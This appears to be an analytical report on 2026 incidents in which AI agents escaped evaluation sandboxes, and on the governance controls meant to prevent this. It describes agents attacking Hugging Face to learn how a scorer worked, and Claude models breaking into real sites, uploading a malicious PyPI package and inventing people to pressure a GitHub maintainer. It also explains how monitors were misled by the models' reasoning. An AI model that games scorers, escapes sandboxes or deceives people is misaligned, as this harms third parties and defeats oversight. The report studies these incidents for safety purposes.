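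The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a way to produce the answer to any task, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. A companion post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised the agents' scores.

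Forlini pointed out that OpenAI had not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. In Vaid's experiments, one sentence about how a team accepted code greatly increased cheating. Without OpenAI's prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents ignored an instruction to stay within the sandbox or never received one, which limits any conclusion about the agents' disposition.

Even with the prompt, the two causes would be hard to separate, because the company had also shaped the model's disposition. OpenAI trained the research model during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. Training sometimes rewarded the model for getting around obstacles, and serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the runs. Willison (2026), who blogs about software, had suspected in early August that the key to what went wrong was that the trouble started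 in training. If so, acting on the late-May sighting could have kept the model from practising the use of the route to the internet, as well as closing that route.

To test this kind of effect directly, Anthropic trained one of its models on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. Its researchers then ran the model through simulated tests, some based on the OpenAI attack. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

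The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can create a dangerous disposition, because the researchers compared the model before and after training. It is much weaker evidence of how much they did so in practice, because all 80 environments were open to cheating, whereas Anthropic flagged just over a tenth of its production mix for faults of any kind. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour, and it was still investigating its July incidents.

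OpenAI could run a similar comparison on the model that led the attack, whose saved versions it has moved into restricted storage. If one was saved before the agents discovered the message board, researchers could give it and the final version the same tasks in a properly sealed sandbox. A large difference between the two would suggest that the model learned much of its behaviour during those weeks, although other training would also have changed it.

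## Incident reports on outside test partners and contractors

OpenAI's agents had to exploit software flaws to get out of their sandbox. Anthropic's Claude got out of several tests through an internet connection that Anthropic did not know about. An outside firm, Irregular, had built those tests, so the people who set up the machines and the people who wrote the model's instructions worked for different companies.

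### Four break-ins from one firm's tests

Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks for AI developers to show what an unreleased model could do if misused. In its *capture the flag* exercises for Claude, the model had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Like OpenAI in its hacking test, Anthropic ran the model without the filters that normally block hacking. The prompt told Claude that the environment was a simulation with no internet access.

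According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It contacted Irregular and the three victims on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

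In the most damaging incident, Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in the simulated company, came across the real website and attacked it. It extracted credentials and reached a database of real records, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 read in an exercise document that the fictional company's staff installed a certain package from PyPI, the public library of Python software. No such package existed, so the model wrote a malicious one and uploaded it to the real PyPI. It spent most of the session opening an account there, which included looking for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but fifteen real computers had already installed it. One was a security company's scanner, which leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter that company's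 database.

In the third incident, an internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses and broke into a real company's application. It later recognised that the company was not part of the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic's July search missed a fourth incident because the AI agent it relied on overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting records for outside investigators. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a third party in January. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for giving up did not work because of a fault in Anthropic's software, not Irregular's. It also broke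 into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. After discovering the incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found nothing else as serious.

The connection therefore went unnoticed for about six months. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its test records, after the tests had finished, and sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. A reviewer would then have had to spot a real attack, often hundreds of steps into a record full of simulated ones.

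Checking the connection before the first run would have taken far less work, though a quick check would not have caught everything. Trying to load an outside web page would have revealed that Opus 4.7's machine had direct internet access. But Mythos 5 got online with credentials it found during the exercise, and the research model got online through its target machines, so a checker would have had to test those routes too.

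### Who left the connection open

The companies have described the cause in two ways that do not quite match. In its July account, Anthropic refers both to a misconfiguration that neither firm knew about and to a "misunderstanding" between them. A misconfiguration is a connection that nobody wanted, but a misunderstanding could mean that Irregular wanted the connection and Anthropic did not realise it.

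Fortune (2026) attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. An unnamed source gave a different account in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The source said the tests had internet access to make them realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side's expectations were unclear.

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It states that the internet access was unintentional, but also argues that controlled access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. It does not explain how the connection came to be open or what Irregular had told its customers. Irregular promises, among other remedies, a clearer process for documenting each test's set-up and agreeing it with the customer, which suggests that a wrong setting was not the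 only cause.

Two other Irregular customers reported incidents like Anthropic's. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that Irregular had also told OpenAI's models during tests that they had no internet access, and that a model had broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta disclosed a similar case. Three developers are unlikely to have independently misread clear instructions, so the error was probably in how Irregular built or described its tests. This does not excuse the developers, because any of them could have tested the connection.

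Irregular's account is weak evidence on the details. It attributes the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three incompatible explanations of the matching name in Irregular's account: human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and the possibility that someone registers a matching name after a test is written. He also complained that an outside reader could not falsify anything in the account. Irregular earns its income from the companies involved and timed its report to follow theirs, so it had little reason to criticise them.

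Running these tests with an open connection looks like an unintended action by both firms. No leader is known to have ordered it, and Anthropic stopped its tests within a day of seeing the evidence. Each firm relied on the other for a fact that neither had checked, much as the companies on the Deepwater Horizon did. The published evidence suggests that the cause was unclear responsibility. Nobody has suggested that Irregular ignored a warning, whereas Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 in India against OpenAI's advice.

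METR, one of the groups that had examined OpenAI's agents, may be able to settle more of this. It agreed to investigate for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and Anthropic's staff may give it confidential information. Anthropic mentions no similar access to Irregular's staff, who know their company's side of events. METR had apparently not published its findings by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published in October, is a separate and fairly light review based only on that risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto it.

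### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said Claude had attacked real systems because its instructions had misled it into thinking they were simulated. By September, the company had withdrawn that claim. It admitted that it had inferred the models' beliefs from what they wrote, and had done so too confidently because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

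The later assessment found two faults in the models. They showed *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

Mythos 5 showed both most clearly. In its reasoning during the incident, the model treated only about 1% of its actions as involving evidence of the real internet. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, one item at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could evidently recognise a real system when it was not carrying out an attack.

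Anthropic also added stronger signs that the internet was real and reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload. The model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45%. It stopped using the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

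The other models went wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. It acted against the site in about 69% of unaltered reruns, in 23% when the site displayed a notice forbidding access, and in none when a message from the operator forbade it. The research model stopped in only 5.5% of reruns from the point where it had originally decided to stop, so that decision was less reassuring than it had looked in July.

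Anthropic also tested a different model in the same situations. OpenAI has not published such a comparison for its own incident. When Anthropic reran the step at which Mythos 5 had chosen to upload the package, Mythos 5 held back in only about 23% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 held back every time. But when Anthropic put Opus 5 in the research model's position, Opus 5 almost always attacked. The Opus 5 tests covered a single step and started from another model's work, so they are a rough guide to how it would behave from the start.

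Organisational structure alone therefore does not fully explain the incidents. The misunderstanding between the firms was necessary, since Anthropic believes that sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents, but it was not sufficient, because most runs with the same kind of fault did no known harm and models reacted differently to the same evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already proposed tracing such events through a chain of causes, as investigators of human error do, so that investigators who find a fault in the model keep looking for faults in the organisation.

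Part of that chain leads back to a choice Anthropic made in training. It trained one version of Mythos 5 on tasks that rewarded accepting failure when the model met a legitimate obstacle, and another version without those tasks. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between runs, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake that probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. In a later experiment, a version trained with a wider set of such tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

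Differing incentives explain this choice better than they explain the open connection. The multitask model would predict it, because staff could tell at once that one version was more pleasant to use, while the loss in alignment was small and uncertain. But the people who chose the second version, whom Anthropic does not identify, had seen its lower scores. They accepted a risk that turned out to be larger than they thought, so the choice is a poor example of an unintended action.

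### What Anthropic now requires of testers

At the end of August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of conditions. It has since resumed outside tests under these conditions, which it also follows in its own tests.

| Condition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| A sandbox with no internet access by default, verified before every evaluation | Nobody had checked all the routes to the internet |
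| A task that the model can solve in principle | Models whose targets had become unreachable looked elsewhere |
| A prompt stating which targets, actions and networks are allowed | The prompts set no limits on where to search for the flag |
| Live monitoring that alerts a person and ends a run that breaks these limits | Staff read only some records, and only afterwards |

Before a series of tests, the partner should have the model try to escape its sandbox, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no internet access can turn out to be false and may lead the model to dismiss what it finds as fake.

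Anthropic's experiments give reasons to doubt that a written limit is enough. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. The model was already pursuing its plan in these reruns, so a clear limit at the start may work better by preventing the plan from forming. However, some of the runs went on for well over a thousand actions, so the effect of an initial limit might fade.

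Monitoring has a similar weakness. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reviews records after the event, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The new live monitors caught all these incidents reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents. A monitor also needs information about what the exercise allows. The filters on Anthropic's public models reacted to the description of a hacking exercise before the model had done anything, so they can't distinguish an approved attack from an unapproved one.

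The condition about solvable tasks would not have been enough in two of the four incidents if partners checked only at the start, because one target shut down after a day and the model disabled the other. Giving models a reliable way to give up might help more. When Anthropic reran the research model with a command for ending the task without penalty, it used the command every time within four steps of losing its target. This result is promising, but it comes from one model in one situation, and the main conditions for partners do not include a working way to give up.

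The conditions also leave much of the checking to the partner. Anthropic promised in July to do more rigorous assurance work with its suppliers, but it has not published who verifies a partner's sandbox or whether any partner has failed. If Anthropic accepts a partner's word that the sandbox is sealed, it will again be relying on an unchecked assurance, although the partner will at least know that it is responsible for the checking.

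### A British test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave models open internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It also had permission to switch off the models' hacking filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it tested seven models in 122 runs in July 2026. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unapproved actions against real people and organisations.

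Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, whereas Irregular put its incidents at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. The two figures cover different models and tasks, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of open access. AISI's task was also very hard. Errors in some of its prompts led agents to conclude that no permitted solution existed, but agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

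AISI noticed much sooner than Anthropic and Irregular had. Three days after the activity began, its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. They stopped all the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had built nothing to watch the test itself.

AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. AISI therefore intended the access, and the failure came more from an outdated decision than from unclear responsibility. It is less clear what the developers had approved, because neither OpenAI's nor AISI's account states whether OpenAI knew that its model would have open access. OpenAI heard of the incident only on 3 August, six days after AISI had contained it. OpenAI has since promised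 to review how it agrees on scope, internet access and incident reporting with outside testers.

The prompt in this test named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. More explicit wording might not have stopped Mythos 5. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes an October follow-up in which the model continued even after AISI told it that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. In Anthropic's September experiment, by contrast, one unambiguous line had stopped the PyPI upload. When Anthropic reran the GitHub case, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, and three other models did so between 0 and 13% of the time.

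### Where incentives may have contributed

Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations and report back. A customer can see whether the results arrive on time and whether the simulated company looks convincing, but not whether every machine is sealed. The multitask model predicts that contractors will neglect safety under these conditions. Contractor-run coal mines in Kentucky had higher injury rates than mines run by their owners. However, Irregular did not blame the deadline, and its contracts, which would show what it was paid for, are not public. The incentive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour.

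From early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features. It later acknowledged that this work had overlooked evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". The likely reason is that its staff were looking for dangers to Anthropic's own systems, and Irregular's machines held nothing of Anthropic's worth stealing. Anthropic was probably not neglecting outside tests to save money, since it was willing to delay its products.

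Outside suppliers can also create risks without testing a model. On 10 April 2026, OpenAI announced a security problem involving a developer tool called Axios and said it was protecting the process that certifies its Mac applications as genuine. *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool* (Abraham, 2026) reported that the company had found no evidence of access to user data or changes to its software. If an attacker could pass off a fake application as OpenAI's, users could not easily tell. OpenAI's announcement did not identify who at the company was responsible for checking the tool, so it is unclear whether someone neglected that job or nobody had been given it.

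## Evidence on approval rules, incentives and the power to stop work

If nobody at a company has the job of checking outside tools, the checks will probably not happen. Most internal controls assign such jobs in advance. The table lists five of these controls, with the failure each addresses and the evidence that it works.

| Control | How it works | Failure it addresses | Evidence of an effect |
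|---|---|---|---|
| Release gate | Nothing ships until a named person or group approves it | A team launches on partial information | Mixed results from surgery and software |
| Separation of duties | Whoever makes a change cannot also approve it | One person edits a live prompt | Closely reviewed software has fewer faults, but nobody assigned the reviews at random |
| Named decision rights | A written rule states who may approve, pause or restart | Each group assumes that another is in charge | Accident reports and reasoning |
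| Stop-work authority | Staff close to the work may halt it or call for help | A warning waits for a manager | A large hospital trial found no clear benefit |
| Pay or promotion that counts safety | Careful work earns something | The multitask problem | Experiments with bank staff |

These measurements come from outside AI. AI developers have published their rules and accounts of single incidents, but without a comparison, these can't show how much harm a rule prevented.

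### Who may approve or block a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior safety staff called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI revised its rules in April 2025, it explained that the group can recommend a launch, further tests or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide whether to accept the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision. In a statement for that year's Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

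The other four developers often revise their policies. Unless otherwise dated, their entries below come from the 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

| Developer | Who decides on a release | Internal use | Small updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025–26) | Leadership, though a board committee can delay | Safety review before staff may use a model | Lighter tests, when the company sees a need |
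| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | 24-hour check before wide use of Mythos Preview (2026) | Full reassessment after a large gain in capability or six months of accumulated improvements |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Large-scale use covered for some risks | New tests if capability rises exceptionally |
| Meta | A leadership team, after specialists' review | High-risk models stay with a core research team | No specific rule |
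| xAI | Designated "risk owners" manage each risk | No specific rule | Review of prompt edits, promised in May 2025 |

Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to a safety veto because two people have to agree. But Jared Kaplan, its Responsible Scaling Officer in 2025, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer, and two founders who want the same model to succeed may well make the same mistake.

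Holders of these rights also have a lot of discretion. METR (2025) found that developers' safety policies commonly include a promise to halt deployment if a dangerous ability emerges before the safeguards are ready. It also noted that there was no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the sections on safeguards don't state how certain the company must be that the safeguards work. A leader can follow such a policy exactly and still approve almost anything. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

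For a long time, the biggest gap in approval rules was the internal use of models. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that rules for internal use appeared to be absent. They proposed that each developer create a board to decide on internal deployment and a team to supervise it. A year later, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, covered internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. Two months after that, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage at Hugging Face.

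OpenAI has since added safety reviews before public launch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to the public, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This rule would have required a decision before staff used the research model more widely, but the July attack began during research, where OpenAI now relies on better sandboxes, monitoring and a ban on live internet access in training. OpenAI also says its safety advisers "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear who must approve an ordinary one.

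Small updates remain hard to cover with approval rules. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but the framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Neither the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users nor the invented prompt about nurses would come near that threshold, although the prompt could kill somebody. Those cases need a separate check on ordinary behaviour before release, like the one OpenAI promised in May 2025.

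### Separating the maker of a change from its approver

Many software companies already require a colleague to review each change to their code. In their 2014 paper *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation on Software Quality*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues compared the parts of three large open-source projects, adjusting for factors such as size and complexity. They estimated that parts with little review had up to two more faults after release than similar parts with thorough coverage. Where reviewers had nominally looked at the code but discussed it little, the estimate was up to five more.

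Reviewers were not assigned at random, so a part that attracts little discussion may have other problems, such as too few people who understand it. The result still suggests that a company should check what its reviewers contribute as well as whether they signed off.

Evidence on approval from outside the team is less favourable. *Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports on surveys of people who build and run software. Teams that needed approval from an outside manager or committee released more slowly, and their changes failed just as often. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or on no approval at all, performed better overall. Companies with riskier software may be more likely to set up committees, so the surveys do not prove that committees are useless. But the results fit Aghion and Tirole's point that a person can hold the right to decide without knowing enough to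 use it.

The evidence therefore best supports requiring a prompt change at a developer such as xAI to be approved by a second engineer who understands the prompt, and also by safety staff if the change could do serious harm. This would have stopped a lone employee acting on impulse, but it would do little to stop an owner who could tell both engineers what to do.

In 2026 OpenAI built software to enforce approval rules in its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that connects every research job in which a model produces output. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that researchers must get an identification number for each job they start. Each time the job asks a model for output, the computers running the model check with Control Room that the number is still valid. If the service breaks down, it refuses every request.

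Jobs that involve agents must also have an approved *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, called the same rigour an aspiration for AI. Control Room can ensure that a job has an approved safety case, but the quality of the case depends on the people who approved it.

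### OpenAI's rules for stopping a run

On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call responders knew that agents in a hacking test were scanning the company's network, and advised that the test could go on. Two months later, OpenAI published a plan, much of it still unfinished, that would change who decides in such a case and what they have to show.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | State in August 2026 |
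|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Attempts to cross a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, getting around another company's security | In development |
| Named teams | Which safety, security and other staff must respond | To be made more specific |
| Decision rights | Who may pause activity, isolate systems, arrange to notify those affected and approve a restart | To be clarified |
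| Thirty-minute rule | What responders do about the most severe alerts | Stated as a present expectation |

OpenAI pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI was working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

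OpenAI's thirty-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before Challenger's launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. A lack of data therefore stops the run, which is valuable when evidence is scarce, as it nearly always is during the first hour of an incident.

The rule might still have failed on 27 June. The alert that day was accurate, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But a responder who expected scanning in a hacking test could have classed the alert as false, or as too minor for the rule. The severity triggers therefore matter as much as the time limit. They include coordination between agents as a warning sign by itself, which would have made the message board harder to dismiss.

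OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Responders then have another 30 minutes, and Control Room can take up to 35 seconds to cut off the model, so an hour could pass before a dangerous run stops. In the July incident, that would have been soon enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with its newer monitors, they raised an alert about half an hour after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But an hour would have been too long to keep Claude's malicious package from spreading through PyPI.

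The one real test came in September, when another OpenAI model found a way onto the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The Tribune reports that OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days. OpenAI responded much faster than it had in June or July, but this is its own account of a single case, at a time when staff had good reason to be alert. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or how many of those interventions followed false alarms.

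Hospitals have tested a similar idea more rigorously. The MERIT study (*The Lancet*, 2005) randomly assigned 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce medical emergency teams. Staff could call the team when a patient met set criteria, such as a dangerously fast heartbeat, without first going through the usual chain of doctors. Calls rose sharply, but the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care did not differ significantly from the rate in the other hospitals. Staff had not called the team for many patients who met the criteria well before they collapsed.

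The trial may have been too small and too short to detect a modest benefit, but it shows that staff can fail to act even when they have clear triggers and permission. OpenAI's automatic alerts remove one source of delay, because no employee has to decide to raise the alarm, though someone must still decide how to respond.

The power to restart work deserves as much attention as the power to stop it. OpenAI stopped its tests on 5 July, and the harm resulted from resuming them two days later. OpenAI promised in its August plan to settle who may approve a restart, which is useful, but that person also needs a standard for deciding when to approve one. After the attack, OpenAI assessed research jobs individually before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

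One possible standard comes from an earlier case, which OpenAI described in July 2026. Before putting a model that had misbehaved back into internal use, staff replayed a small set of situations in which it had taken unwanted actions, this time with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be of low severity. Such a replay is a sensible minimum, although it covers only the kinds of misbehaviour staff already know about. After 5 July, somebody would at least have had to know that the message board existed before staff could replay the agents' use of it.

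### What happened when hospitals had to use a checklist

Surgery provides the best comparison between a rule that worked in a trial and the same rule after it became compulsory. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, asking about allergies and counting the instruments. The checklist is a kind of release gate, because the operation should not go ahead until the team has finished each part.

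*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals around the world, from Seattle to a district hospital in Tanzania. Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to adopt such checklists and required public reports of how often they used them. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 of these hospitals.

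| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% before, 0.65% after (not significant) |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% before, 3.82% after (not significant) |

The Ontario study was far larger, so it is unlikely to have missed a big effect by chance. Its margin of error allows for a fall in the odds of death of up to about a fifth, which would matter a great deal across a province, but not for anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

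The hospitals' different starting points may explain part of the gap. Half of the hospitals in Haynes and colleagues' study were in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the richer countries it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals probably already did many of the things on the list. Neither study had a control group over the same period, so other improvements could have contributed to the larger fall.

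The way hospitals introduced the checklist probably mattered too. At the eight trial sites, local teams trained the staff, and researchers collected data on what happened in the operating room. Even there, staff completed a set of six basic safety steps in only 57% of operations after the checklist was introduced, up from 34% before. Ontario's hospitals used the checklist in nearly every operation by their own account. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for its results was that many teams had not really used the checklist.

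In a randomised trial, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals in random order. They reported in 2015 that complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. The checklist helped even in this richer setting, so weak use is a better explanation of Ontario's result than high starting standards alone.

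If a regulator or chief executive counts completed reviews, the multitask model predicts that an AI developer's teams will fill in the forms but may neglect the discussion meant to go with them, because the forms take little effort and nobody sees the discussion. A developer could instead occasionally plant a known fault in a model or training environment and measure how often reviewers find it.

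### Changing what the work earns

A company can also change what people gain by being careful without changing its rules. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, published in 2015, Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran experiments with loan officers from Indian banks. The officers assessed past loan applications, whose outcomes the researchers already knew, under randomly assigned pay schemes. Some earned a bonus for each loan they approved. Others earned money when a loan was repaid and lost money when the borrower defaulted.

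Loan officers who shared in the losses examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. Bonuses for approvals also affected officers' judgement, leading them to rate loans as less risky. This is a concern for release committees, because a product manager whose promotion depends on a launch may sincerely come to believe that the model is safe, and a rule against lying would not prevent that.

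Good pay design helped the loan officers more than it could easily help an AI developer, because lenders find out fairly soon whether a borrower repays. Serious harm from a model is rare and may appear long after launch, so a bonus for avoiding it would mostly reward luck. Cole and colleagues also found that incentives worked less well when officers had to wait for their money. A developer would do better to reward results it can see early, such as faults that staff find before release, while checking that staff don't inflate their counts with trivial ones.

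Anthropic tried something closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, removing the competing work. From April 2026 it redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and moved some researchers from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

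This changed incentives without changing anyone's pay. During those months, engineers could not get ahead by shipping features, and the quickest way to resume shipping them was to finish the security work. The exit criteria also gave engineers a task they could complete, rather than vague advice to be more careful.

Anthropic lists many results, such as cutting the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to sensitive systems, and setting its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes are real, but they are what the teams set out to produce. Anthropic has not published a measure of how much they reduced break-ins or accidents, and no similar group of engineers was left out of the effort for comparison.

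The effort's main omission was tests run by outside partners, which fits the multitask model well. When leaders define the work by criteria, teams have a reason to meet those criteria and little reason to look beyond them. The omission could equally have come from how security staff drew up the original list of threats, in which case better incentives would not have helped.

### Delay, empty signatures and ways around the gate

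OpenAI's new controls show how much delay can disrupt a developer's work. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models that the company meant to release, and said that its largest planned run was on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" for as long as the upgrades took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The delay also affects safety researchers, who use the same computers. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI moved their work to the secured systems first.

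OpenAI's safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing is monitored. If half were, the total cost of running models would rise by 10%.

A pause is worth its cost if the alert is likely enough to be real. Suppose pausing a run wastes $100,000 but would prevent $10 million of damage if the break-in were real. Pausing then pays off whenever the chance of a real break-in is above 1%. If responders still cannot rule out a break-in after half an hour, the chance will usually be higher than that, so the thirty-minute rule is reasonable even if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary. The rule is less reasonable if false alarms are so frequent that people stop taking alarms seriously.

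Requiring more signatures can also make each one a weaker check. In the experiments with mice and charities, people behaved worse when they thought their own refusal would change nothing, and the fifth person to sign a release form may think the same. A developer can reduce this risk by giving each reviewer a different question and making one named person responsible for the whole decision. This advice is based mainly on reasoning, but cases such as the Deepwater Horizon, where it was unclear who had the final say, give it some support.

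Strict approval rules also encourage people to choose changes that avoid review. If a new model needs weeks of review and a prompt edit needs none, a team under pressure will try to solve its problem with a prompt edit. A review threshold has a similar effect, because a team can split a large update into several that each fall below it. Anthropic's six-month limit on accumulated improvements addresses this. xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes in May 2025, and the instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler went live that July in a code update.

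A company can find out how many changes bypass approval by comparing the log of every change that went live with the list of changes that reviewers approved. The people who run the approval process have little reason to do this, since every mismatch counts against them.

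## Evidence on internal audit, reporting channels and outside inspection

An *internal audit* team could make that comparison without its findings reflecting badly on its own work, because its members work for the company but report to the board, not to the managers whose controls they check. Outside inspectors are even more independent but usually see less. Staff who already know of a breach need a safe way to report it.

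### The three lines model applied to one rule

Many large companies organise their checks by the *three lines model*, a scheme from the Institute of Internal Auditors. Staff in the first line do the work and manage its risks. The second line helps them and challenges their decisions. The third line, internal audit, tells the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

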